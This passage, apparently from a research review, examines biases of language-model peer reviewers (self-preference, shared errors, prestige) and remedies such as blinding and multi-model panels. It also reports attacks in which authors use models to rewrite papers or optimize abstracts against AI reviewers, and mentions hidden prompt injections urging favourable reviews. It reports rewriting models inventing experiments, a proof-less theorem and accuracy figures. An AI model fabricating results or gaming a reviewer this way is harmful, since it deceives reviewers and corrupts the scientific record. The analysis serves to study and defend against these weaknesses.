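If familiarity explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among outputs that are all highly familiar. On coding it was 1.48, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61, so familiarity was probably not the whole cause there. The medical ratio of 1.03 was significantly but only slightly above 1, and the instruction tasks showed no self-preference in this group. Outputs within a quarter can still differ in perplexity, so the comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of perplexity. The higher-perplexity quarters provide little evidence because few of the judges' own outputs fell into them.

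Recognition made a much clearer difference in the coding results. Judges were lenient toward their own code when they recognized it and strict when they didn't. The medical results moved in the same direction, but the ratio was only 1.01 even for recognized answers. Results for recognized and unrecognized answers barely differed on instructions.

These figures don't show that recognition caused the leniency. If judges were lenient only because they recognized their own code, they should treat their own unrecognized code like anyone else's, which would give a ratio near 1 instead of 0.72. A judge might instead identify a program as its own because the program looks right to it, and pass it for the same reason. Length could also contribute, since Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to check.

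### When the judge learns who wrote the text

Researchers can also test recognition by telling the judge who wrote the text. In the labeling experiment by Chae and colleagues described earlier, calling a selection the judge's "own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

A repeat of the labeling test used research proposals, which are closer to papers. Labeling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of ten and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. A belief about authorship is therefore enough to change a score, though not always upward.

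Chae and colleagues take the lack of self-preference in their unlabeled test as evidence against familiarity as an explanation. Each model's choices did follow a recognizable pattern, since a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But all the models picked story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, so the experiment tested for a preference for familiar choices rather than familiar wording.

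Current models favor their own answers when they can read the prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practicing doctors and ranked all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it. All eight models showed the effect.

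The judges favored their own answers even without labels, and adding the authors' names weakened that preference slightly, by 0.094 positions. This counts against conscious-style recognition, in which a judge works out that it wrote an answer and then rewards it. Names should have strengthened the preference if judges were doing that. The evidence is not decisive, because a model may not know its own version name, or may avoid obvious favoritism when it does.

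### Writing and judging by the same standards

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on judgments about which of two answers is better. If the raters liked thorough, confident answers, the model will tend to write such answers and may also rate them highly when it judges. It would then rank its own answers higher than other models do, even without recognizing them as its own. This could explain the results of Ansari and colleagues just as well as recognition does.

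If a model prefers its own text because it writes and judges by the same standards, the preference is a bias only if those standards are wrong. A model that learned to value accurate answers, and therefore writes them, is right to score them highly. If it also learned to value a confident tone, it will reward something that has no bearing on whether the research is sound.

*Beyond the Surface* found more self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B before preference training than after it. The model's DBG score, which measures how much more often it picks its own answers than the "gold" judges do, was 25.6 points before the training and 0.2 after. The untrained model was probably a poor judge, and guessing could account for much of its score, but the result doesn't support the idea that preference training creates the bias.

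Chen and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. When compared with each other, the resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, while the versions their developers had trained separately scored 6.1 and 7.6. Shared training therefore seems to reduce self-preference, as the explanation predicts. However, the models may have written more similar answers, leaving less for either to prefer. The training also taught them to imitate conversations rather than to satisfy raters, so the experiment tests shared training in general.

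In a further test, another model rewrote both answers in the same style. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Familiarity, recognition or a shared taste in style could each explain the drop. The remaining self-preference must have come from the content of the answers, traces of the original wording or poor judgment.

### Missing the errors it would make

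A model that gets a fact wrong will tend to accept the same error in a paper it reviews. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Nine judges, working without an answer key, graded 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions.

The researchers measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answer, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

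similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.39.

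All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After adjusting for the models' real accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

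The likely mechanism is that a judge without an answer key has to work out each answer itself, and it accepts a wrong answer that matches its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports this pattern and finds that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understate that of stronger ones.

Shared errors also fit an odd result in Pombal and colleagues' coding test. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 6.0 for its own failed code but 9.0 for GPT-5's. Self-recognition can explain the higher ratio only if GPT-oss-120B mistook GPT-5's code for its own. The result is easier to explain if the two OpenAI models share blind spots.

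Models also miss errors in their own output that they can catch elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared identical errors in a model's own output and in text from outside. Most models corrected the outside error more often, and the measured blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding the word "Wait" after the output reduced it by 89.3%. The models were therefore able to fix such errors but often didn't without the added word.

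This blind spot should matter most when a research agent checks a draft in the same session that produced it. A model that receives the finished paper in a new session reads it as outside text, even if it wrote the paper. A new session would not help the model catch errors that come from a false belief, because it holds that belief in every session.

### Why a famous name works

The bias toward prestige needs a different explanation, because a university's name has almost no effect on how familiar a paper is to the model. Suppose that replacing a famous university with an unknown one changes five tokens in a 10,000-token paper. Even if the model finds each new token 1,000 times less probable than the one it replaced, the paper's perplexity rises by only about 0.35%. Self-recognition doesn't explain the bias either, since the judge wrote neither version.

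The most plausible cause is that training text mentions famous universities alongside prizes, influential papers and praise, so their names make favorable words more probable when a model writes a review. The invented CVs described earlier show that one model has such associations, but not that they determine its review scores. A direct test would train some copies of a model on articles that praise an invented university and others on articles that criticize it, then compare the scores they give the same paper when it is attributed to that university.

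Labels that name AI models have similar effects. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them across three commercial judges. Gemini appeared to underrate text labeled as its own. A difference in reputation can explain that, unlike a preference for one's own text. Chae and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which judges most favored text attributed to an expert, followed by text attributed to an ordinary person and then to a language model.

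### What each explanation recommends

Familiarity is a partial cause. Judges do favor predictable text, but perplexity left much of the language bias unexplained, along with the self-preference in coding. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several models and giving each one less weight on text that it finds especially predictable. To do this, a conference would need the models' probabilities, which some developers don't provide.

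The evidence that judges favor work they recognize as their own is strong when a label identifies the work as theirs, and much weaker when they have to infer it. The easiest response is to remove such labels and review in a new session. Disguising a paper's style would also be worth testing, but it would not address errors in the content.

A model may prefer its own text because it judges writing by the same standards it uses to write. This explanation is still plausible, but it is hard to separate from the possibility that the model recognizes its own text. Shared standards are a reason to use a reviewer from another developer and to compare its scores with those of human experts, because two models can share a standard that people reject. Clearer criteria help less than one might expect, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when software could check every criterion.

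The evidence for shared errors is strongest on questions with definite answers, and they are probably the most important cause when models judge whether a paper is sound. Adding more model reviewers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate judges shared even more of their errors, including judges from different developers. Running the code, checking the proofs and asking a human specialist would be more likely than adding another model to catch a mistake that all the models make.

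Prestige bias has the simplest remedy, which is to remove authors' names and affiliations before giving the paper to the model. This works unless the model can identify the authors from the research.

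## Can authors raise scores by having a model rewrite their papers?

If a reviewing model responds to wording that is irrelevant to the research, an author can have another model change the wording until the score rises. Baumann and colleagues call this paper laundering. The author's software gives a rewriting model the manuscript and a model's review of it, then submits the new version without anyone checking it. The rewriting model addresses a particular reviewer's criticisms, unlike in the single-pass polishing described earlier. Reported gains range from almost nothing to about two points out of ten.

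### Rewriting the whole paper

Baumann and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from the ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote them under four sets of instructions. The rewriter had to address every weakness in the review while keeping the figures, the tables and roughly the same length. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the papers before and after, giving 24 combinations of rewriter, instructions and scorer. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across the combinations, and the rise was significant in nearly all of them. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

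Noise is unlikely to explain the rise, even though Baumann and colleagues report no control group of unedited papers. They didn't pick papers for their low scores, so noise alone should raise about as many scores as it lowers. If scores vary between runs as much as Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured in similar models, the average change over 60 papers has a standard error of only about 0.09.

A gain of 0.45 points is half the gap between GPT-5's average scores for accepted and rejected papers in Fichtl and colleagues' sample. If a model writes only one of a paper's four reviews, that gain raises the paper's average score by about 0.11.

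The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But because GPT models did all the rewriting, the GPT reviewers may favor GPT prose, or they may raise their scores more easily whichever model does the rewriting. Adding a Claude rewriter would help separate these explanations. If self-preference is the cause, the Claude reviewer should raise its scores more for Claude's rewrites than for GPT's, and the GPT reviewers should raise theirs less.

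The confident rewrites described earlier, all by Claude Opus 5, raised the scores from GPT-5.5 slightly and lowered those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. That fits with GPT reviewers being easier to sway, but those rewrites didn't respond to a review, and missing references to appendices may have lowered Sonnet's scores.

Laundering added a net 23 hedging words and about 10 emphatic words to the average paper. Scores still rose, but the reviewers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment penalized much heavier hedging. In a 7,500-word paper, 23 more hedging words is an increase of about three per thousand words, a quarter of the increase in that experiment's hedged versions.

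### Ten rounds of small edits

Hatzel and colleagues tried more cautious rewriting on the 984 computational-linguistics submissions described earlier. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, scored every paper on a five-point scale and then made one small edit to it in response to one criticism.

Hatzel and colleagues tested three rewriting instructions. The first allowed only cosmetic edits. The second, called "default", followed Baumann and colleagues' wording but left out the parts that could lead to deeper changes. The third let the model invent evidence. As a control, they rescored the unedited papers ten times. The effect size in the table is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

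| Instruction | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Default | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Invention allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |

With cosmetic edits, about nine more papers per hundred rose in score and six fewer fell than with no edits. The effect sizes are consistent with nearly every change being half a point, the smallest step on the scale. If so, the average gain was about 0.07 points, or 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The gain was larger for papers that the conference had rejected, 42% of which rose in score and 19% of which fell. By the same calculation, they gained about 0.26 points on a ten-point scale.

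The default instruction had no significant effect, with a p-value of 0.012. Hatzel and colleagues required a value below 0.001, which is stricter than their twelve tests called for. It is unclear whether this is a failure to reproduce Baumann and colleagues' result, because the paper labels its instructions inconsistently. In its appendix, the wording closest to Baumann and colleagues' appears under the label for cosmetic edits, which had the clearest effect. If the appendix is right, the instruction modeled on theirs did raise scores. As printed, both instructions also told the editor not to change a paper's meaning, so neither repeated the original experiment.

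Hatzel and colleagues expected invented evidence to raise scores the most, but it raised them less than cosmetic editing did. When allowed to invent evidence, the editing model almost always described experiments that nobody had run. The researchers suggest that these additions contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much. The first explanation is better, since a made-up experiment is already a serious invention.

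### How large is the real gain?

Measured on the same scale, Baumann and colleagues' rewriting raised scores about three times as much as Hatzel and colleagues' cosmetic edits, most likely because the rewriter could change more. It could rework every section at once and fill gaps that the reviewer had pointed out. Hatzel and colleagues' editor made at most ten small changes, and a second check blocked edits of the wrong kind. Baumann and colleagues describe their result as cosmetic, but Hatzel and colleagues argue that the rewriter's instructions invited substantial revision.

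The confident rewrites by Claude Opus 5 support this explanation. They changed only the style and raised GPT-5.5's average score by just 0.07 points, so much of the 0.45-point increase probably came from responding to the review, whether with useful clarification or invented material.

The choice of models could also matter. GPT-5.4 was the most effective rewriter in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, and Qwen3.6-35B may be a weaker editor. Qwen is also a noisy reviewer. When it reviewed each paper three times with the prompt used in the editing experiment, the scores weren't all the same for 79% of papers. This noise makes a real gain harder to detect, though it doesn't reduce the average gain.

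Cosmetic rewriting alone probably raises scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Rewriting the whole paper in response to a review may raise them by about half a point. Running both procedures on the same papers with the same models would show how much of the difference comes from the procedure.

### Tuning the abstract to a reviewer's scores

Two studies from 2026 changed only each paper's abstract. Like the SCOPE tool described earlier, their software tried many versions and used a model reviewer's scores to find better ones.

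Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested paraphrased abstracts on manuscripts that had been written for five conferences but not accepted. Model reviewers had given each manuscript less than half the maximum score. The ICLR manuscripts averaged 4.2 out of ten with their original abstracts and 4.6 with ordinary paraphrases. Paraphrases tuned to raise the reviewer's score brought the average to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model wrote them.

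Some of that rise may be luck, because the software kept the best of about 250 versions of each abstract.

Scores from a reviewer that had no part in choosing the winner avoid this problem. Averaged over the five conferences' scales, the original papers scored 2.7. The tuned versions scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer they were tuned to and 3.2 to 3.8 with other reviewers, so between a third and three fifths of the gain carried over. An author can therefore benefit without knowing which model will review the paper.

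The gain was also larger when the same model wrote the paraphrases and reviewed the paper, clearly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but only slightly for Gemini 2.5. Kaneko attributes this to self-preference. The evidence is better than Baumann and colleagues' because the models that wrote the paraphrases came from several developers. However, Kaneko compares each model with an average of the others, and Sonnet 4's paraphrases did well in general, so part of its advantage may be that it paraphrases well.

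*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often tuning works, because a model reviewed each paper eight times before its abstract was rewritten and eight times after. The researchers used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI, and rewrote the abstracts in three ways. One kept the meaning the same, one created a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the claims.

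About 38% of papers received significantly higher ratings with at least one of their three reworded abstracts. The study's headline gains, 1.31 points out of ten from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT-5.4 Mini, are averages over only those papers. If the other papers' ratings did not change on average, the average gains across all papers were about 0.5 and 0.33 points. Some of the significant increases were probably due to chance, because with three attempts per paper and a 5% threshold for each, up to 14% of papers could pass even if rewording had no effect.

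Soundness and contribution scores rose more than presentation scores, although a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. Better prose doesn't seem to explain the increases. When measured with GPT-2 XL, an old language model, the abstracts written from a summary were slightly less predictable than the originals, and the other two kinds were about as predictable. This is evidence against the idea that scores rose because the new text was more familiar, though different text may be predictable to the reviewing models.

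The technique worked less often when a different model or prompt produced the final reviews. Li and colleagues note that the gain among successes stayed about the same size. This is partly because they count only fairly large gains as successes.

Published journal articles were harder to influence. The technique succeeded on four of 20 *Nature Communications* papers with Gemini and on one with GPT-5.4 Mini. Chance alone would produce one success in 20. The abstract makes up about 1.5% of these longer papers, compared with 3.5% of the conference papers. The journal articles were also good enough to publish, which may have left less room for improvement.

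Tuning one conference paper's abstract took about five minutes and cost $1. In a test on a single paper, a budget about 17 times larger raised the score by roughly another point, so authors who can pay for more attempts may have an advantage.

### Gaming or honest improvement?

A rewrite that raises a paper's score may also improve the paper. Authors routinely revise their work in response to reviews, and a reviewer who asks for a clearer description of the method should raise the score after getting one. On this view, using a model to speed up such revisions benefits both authors and readers.

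Baumann and colleagues reply that no new experiments support the changes and that nobody checks them. They inspected five laundered papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some added unsupported material. One paper gained a set of experiments with invented accuracy figures, another gained a theorem without a proof, and a third gained a section of generic answers to reviewers' questions. Other additions were interpretations of the results that the experiments didn't support.

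This is good evidence that laundering can deceive a reviewer, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Baumann and colleagues chose only five papers, all from those with large gains, where invention may be most common. Some changes were useful. One rewrite added a section on societal impact to a paper about making undetectable deepfakes, and Baumann and colleagues concede that this was not a bad idea.

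The studies of tuned abstracts are stronger evidence of gaming, because the body of the paper stayed the same. Kaneko also had three doctoral students compare 64 tuned abstracts with the originals. On a scale where 2 means identical in meaning, their average ratings were between 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. A clearer abstract might justify a somewhat higher soundness score by helping a reviewer find the evidence in the paper, but it is harder to see why it would justify a larger rise for soundness than for presentation.

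People seem to prefer some automated rewrites to the originals. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a system that revises a paper's text, but not its tables of results, to raise its scores on criteria that predict citations. Three people who had or were working toward relevant doctorates compared each revised paper with its original, without knowing which was which. At least two of the three preferred the revision in 287 of 364 pairs (79%). All three preferred it in 174 pairs, and none did in 12.

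This is the best available evidence that rewriting can produce real improvement, but it doesn't justify laundering. Zhao and colleagues told their system not to alter the science, whereas Baumann and colleagues required theirs to address every criticism. The raters also compared two versions side by side, so better prose could decide their choice when the versions were otherwise equal. Their preferences don't show whether a reviewer who saw only the revision would have given it a higher score, or whether it would have deserved one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system may have introduced subtle inaccuracies, which the raters could easily have missed.

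### Human reviews of both versions

Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review both the original and the edited version of many papers. No experiment on laundering has done this. Kaneko compared the raised scores with real ICLR reviews, but those reviewers had seen only the original papers.

Such a study would assign the two versions of each paper to different people, who wouldn't know that another version existed. Model reviewers would score both versions too. If human scores rose as much as the models' scores, the rewriting probably improved the papers, but if only the models' scores rose, the rewriting would have exploited a bias. Separate marks for presentation and soundness would help interpret results in between. For example, people might give the rewritten versions higher marks only for presentation, while the models also gave them higher marks for soundness.

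The study could be fairly small. Suppose one person's rating of a paper typically differs by 1.5 points from the average of all possible reviewers. With one human review of each version, about 170 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.45-point gain. With three human reviews of each version, about 60 papers would be enough. Both numbers would be higher if rewriting changes some papers' scores more than others'.

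Human scores alone would not show whether a rewrite improved a paper, because an invented experiment can fool human reviewers as well as models. The original authors know which experiments they ran, so they could mark every false or unsupported addition in the rewritten version. Researchers could then compare papers that gained such additions with papers that gained only clearer text.

### Why the rules allow it

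Under its 2026 call for papers, ICML lets authors use language models to help with writing or research, but rejects any paper containing a prompt injection, which is text, often invisible to people, that instructs a model to review the paper favorably. Li and colleagues report that ICLR and the computer-vision conference CVPR treat such hidden instructions as collusion.

The distinction makes sense even though both methods can serve the same purpose. A hidden instruction offers nothing to human readers, so there is little doubt about why it is there, and organizers can find it by inspecting the file. A reworded abstract is visible to everyone and may also help human readers, so nobody can tell from the text whether the author wanted to be clearer or to please a model. A ban on rewriting would also hurt authors who use models to write in a second language.

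Some conferences encourage authors to get AI feedback before they submit. ICML offered it before the 2026 deadline through a tool from Google. The organizers intended authors to revise in response to that feedback, but software can use the same kind of feedback to revise a paper automatically until its score rises.

Conferences hold authors responsible for everything in their papers, so an author who submits invented results can face a misconduct charge even if a model wrote them. Authors therefore have a good reason to read what the model produced, but this rule does not stop them from keeping whichever truthful wording scores best.

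### Rewritten papers grow more alike

Baumann and colleagues argue that laundering would push papers toward whatever style the reviewing models reward, even if every rewrite were accurate. They used software to turn each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then compared the lists. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between papers rose from 0.497 before laundering to 0.529 after.

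Baumann and colleagues call the effect size of 1.02 large. But that figure is the average change divided by the spread of the changes, so it shows that most pairs of papers moved closer together, but not how far. Their significance test also treats 6,903 overlapping pairs as independent, although they all come from 60 papers. The direction of the change is believable, but less certain than the test suggests.

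Part of the reason may be that model reviews contain similar requests for different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the 60 papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews at ICLR appeared in fewer than 1%. If rewriting models answer the same questions in different papers, they will add similar passages. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that essays also became more alike when models revised them, but less so when the model had an expert's feedback on the draft. Specific human criticism might therefore limit the convergence. A wider range of rewriting models might also limit it, as Baumann and colleagues used only two, both from OpenAI.

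## Which remedies reduce these biases, and what do they cost?

Organizers can withhold information from a model reviewer, alter the text it reads, change the model, or limit which decisions depend on its score. Withholding information is the easiest remedy and works best against prestige bias.

### Hiding names and affiliations

A model has only the text it receives, so software can delete the author line and anyone can check the result. Howell and colleagues argue in *Prestige over Merit* that this makes blinding easier to enforce for a model than for people, who often recognize well-known authors anyway. The software also has to remove acknowledgments, grant numbers and links to the authors' code. Web search has to be off, because the model could otherwise look up the title and find a public preprint.

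Labels identifying the model that wrote a text should be removed too, since Chae and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own. ICLR's new statements on AI use are a harder case because some model reviewers mark a paper down when they read that an AI agent did the research, but a reader may have good reason to want that information. The conference could withhold the statement from model reviewers and show it to the human area chairs, who can ask to see the code.

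Deleting names doesn't help if the model can work out who the authors are, as GPT-4o-mini did for six of the ten articles in Howell and colleagues' study. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested how well models could identify a paper's author from its title and abstract alone. For each paper, a model ranked five possible authors, one of them real and the others experts on similar topics. Qwen2.5-72B put the real author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers doing the same task on machine-learning papers did so 11% of the time.

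This contrast makes the model look better than it is, because the people did worse than chance. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the model was right about twice as often.

The model's success also depended heavily on the other four names, apparently because it was recognizing the topic more than the person. Gloire and Mitra had it list likely authors until its combined confidence passed 50%. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, the list averaged 1.8 names and included the real author 84% of the time. With the most closely matched experts, it averaged 2.8 names and included the author 51.5% of the time, but picking that many of the five names at random would include the author 56% of the time.

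A full manuscript offers more clues to who wrote it, and *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2022) describes a system that identifies authors from a paper's text and citations. But a prestige bias survives blinding only if the model identifies the authors and their identity affects its score. Nobody seems to have measured how often both happen with anonymous papers. As a precaution, organizers could ask the model in a separate session who wrote each paper, and send any paper it recognizes to a different reviewer.

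### What blinding did in human trials

Blinding can help even when reviewers can sometimes identify the author. In the best-known trial, the *American Economic Review* hid the author's name on every other submission for two years. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, reports that referees were more critical and acceptance rates lower when the name was hidden. Authors at near-top universities and outside academia lost the most. Blinding had little effect on authors at top-ranked universities, low-ranked universities and colleges. Howell and colleagues cite the trial as showing that authors from top-ranked institutions lost out, but Blank did not find this.

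*Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, Snodgrass's 2006 literature review, reports that acceptance rates for some groups in this trial fell by more than seven percentage points. Referees still correctly identified 45.6% of the authors whose names the journal had hidden. If they treated those papers like named ones, perfect blinding would have had nearly twice the effect.

According to Laband, in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*, Blank's findings persuaded the journal's board to adopt double-blind review. The American Economic Association later abandoned it because of the cost and because search engines had made authors too easy to find, according to *Emerging trends in peer review*. Neither reason applies to a model reviewer that has no web access.

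A newer trial, *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025), comes closer to a counterfactual pair because two blind and two non-blind reviewers scored each of 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference. Blinding shrank the score gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions by around 30%, and the gap between students and other authors by over 60%. The remaining institution gap could reflect better submissions or blind reviewers recognizing the work.

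The main argument against blinding is that names help reviewers find good research. Uchida checked citations five years later and found that the papers blind review would have selected did about as well as those chosen by non-blind review would have done, ruling out an average difference of more than five citations. Names should help most when reviewers have little else to judge, and these reviewers saw only a two-page summary of each paper. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, also found that the two kinds of review predicted eventual publication about equally well. Blinding a model therefore probably reduces its accuracy only slightly, although no comparable trial has used model reviewers.

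Blinding does not reduce bias from writing style, because the reviewer still reads the same prose. In the experiment on confident and hedged writing, the papers were anonymous, but all six models still gave the confident versions higher soundness scores.

### Disguising who wrote the text

A model may also recognize its own style without any label. In December 2025, Mahbub and Feng tested a way to disguise that style in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The study focused on pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, where self-preference does harm.

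Before the judging, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. Judges then chose the right answer more often. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Chose the right answer, original text | Chose the right answer, two words changed | Recognized its own text, original | Recognized its own text, two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
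| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The improvement is modest, since three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. The table only partly supports that explanation, because Mistral improved the most although it hardly ever recognized its own text even before the word changes. Their control is more convincing, because the judges' choices changed much less when the same word changes were made to another model's answer. Human annotators who compared 500 answers with their altered versions saw no difference in quality.

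The disguise can also make a judge reject its own answer when that answer is right. Across all pairs with exactly one right answer, six of the nine judges became more accurate and three less accurate. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell the most, by 2.8%.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise. They had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-preference and self-recognition rose. They suggest that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. Another possible explanation is that a judge weakens an answer it disagrees with when paraphrasing it.

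A later test suggests that some of these judges had little self-preference to remove. Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction for ordinary mistakes to the same task. Llama 4 Scout still favored its own wrong answers by 6.5 percentage points, but Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B chose their own wrong answers less often than those of other models. Some of the errors that the word changes corrected may therefore have been ordinary mistakes rather than self-preference.

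It is unclear whether any of this would work on a whole paper, because two words that are noticeable in a short explanation are a negligible part of a 7,500-word manuscript.

### Paraphrasing papers before review

Conferences could also paraphrase submissions to undo wording that an author has tuned to raise a model's score. Kaneko tested this on the optimized abstracts described earlier, and paraphrasing them again removed only part of the score inflation.

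A conference wouldn't know which passage an author had tuned, so Kaneko also paraphrased between one and ten randomly chosen paragraphs outside the abstract. Scores fell gradually as he paraphrased more paragraphs, but by less than when he paraphrased the abstract. The drop is surprising because the tuned abstract was still there. Perhaps the abstract's effect depended on the surrounding text, or perhaps paraphrasing lowers any paper's score. Paraphrasing papers with untuned abstracts would distinguish between these explanations. An author who knew about the defense could also tune against it by keeping only wording whose score stays high after the paper is paraphrased.

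The larger risk is that paraphrasing changes the science. In a coding version of Mahbub and Feng's experiment, a model restyled working programs, and about 2% of the new versions no longer gave the same output. The researchers found these errors by running the programs, but prose has no equivalent test. If a paraphrase has a 1% chance of damaging each paragraph, a 60-paragraph paper has a 45% chance of at least one error. Changing "at most" to "about" could make a theorem false, and the author would lose points for a mistake the conference introduced.

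If the reviewing model does the paraphrasing, it rewrites every paper in the style that the model favors. That treats the papers equally, but it makes the presentation score meaningless and may inflate the other scores. The failed attempt to disguise text also suggests that the model would still favor content it agrees with. It would be safer to have another developer's model write the paraphrase, use that version only to score soundness, and score presentation on the original. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

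### Using several different models

Suppose reviewers A, B and C score a paper written by a model from A's family. A gives its own family's papers 0.6 extra points, and all three give machine-written prose 0.3 extra points.

| Reviewers | Family bonus | Machine-prose bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average of B and C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

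Averaging reduces the family bonus, and excluding A removes it. Neither changes the 0.3 points that all the reviewers give, and adding more models with the same preference wouldn't either. Taking the median would also leave only the 0.3 points if the reviewers otherwise agreed, but when they don't, A's bonus can still move the median.

Exclusion can unfairly lower a paper's score if the reviewers differ in strictness. If A, B and C normally give average scores of 8, 6 and 4, most papers would average 6, but papers from A's family would lose their most generous reviewer and average 5. Removing a bonus of 0.2 would therefore lower their scores by a full point. Current models differ this much. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were nearly four points apart on the same ICLR submissions. The solution is to have all the reviewers score a common set of human-written papers, then subtract each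 reviewer's average on that set from its other scores.

Organizers also need to know which model wrote a paper to exclude related models. Authors may not disclose this, and many papers contain text from several models. Without that information, averaging is the best available option.

Mahbub and Feng recommend both exclusion and majority votes, but no study has measured how much either reduces bias in scores for whole papers. Kaneko's results allow a rough estimate for tuned abstracts. If an author tunes an abstract to one model on a panel of three, the panel's average score rises by about 54% to 74% as much as that model's score. The panel therefore removes between a quarter and a half of the advantage, and less if the author can query all three models.

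### Steering the model from the inside

It is also possible to change how a model processes text. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to find the direction in those numbers that corresponds to self-preference and push the model the other way. Their simpler method works like this:

steering vector = (average activations in unbiased choices) − (average activations in biased choices)

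steered activations = original activations + m × steering vector

Here m sets the strength of the push. A second method searches for a vector that makes the fair choice more likely and the biased choice less likely.

The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families voted on which summary was better. If the judge picked its own summary and the three models disagreed with that choice, the study counted it as unjustified. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the judge on the three models' verdicts. The table shows how often each method reversed the judge's original choice.

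| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimized vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

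A good method would score high in the first column and low in the other two. The averaged vectors reversed nearly all the unjustified choices but also nearly all the justified ones, so they mostly made the judge pick the other summary, regardless of which was better.

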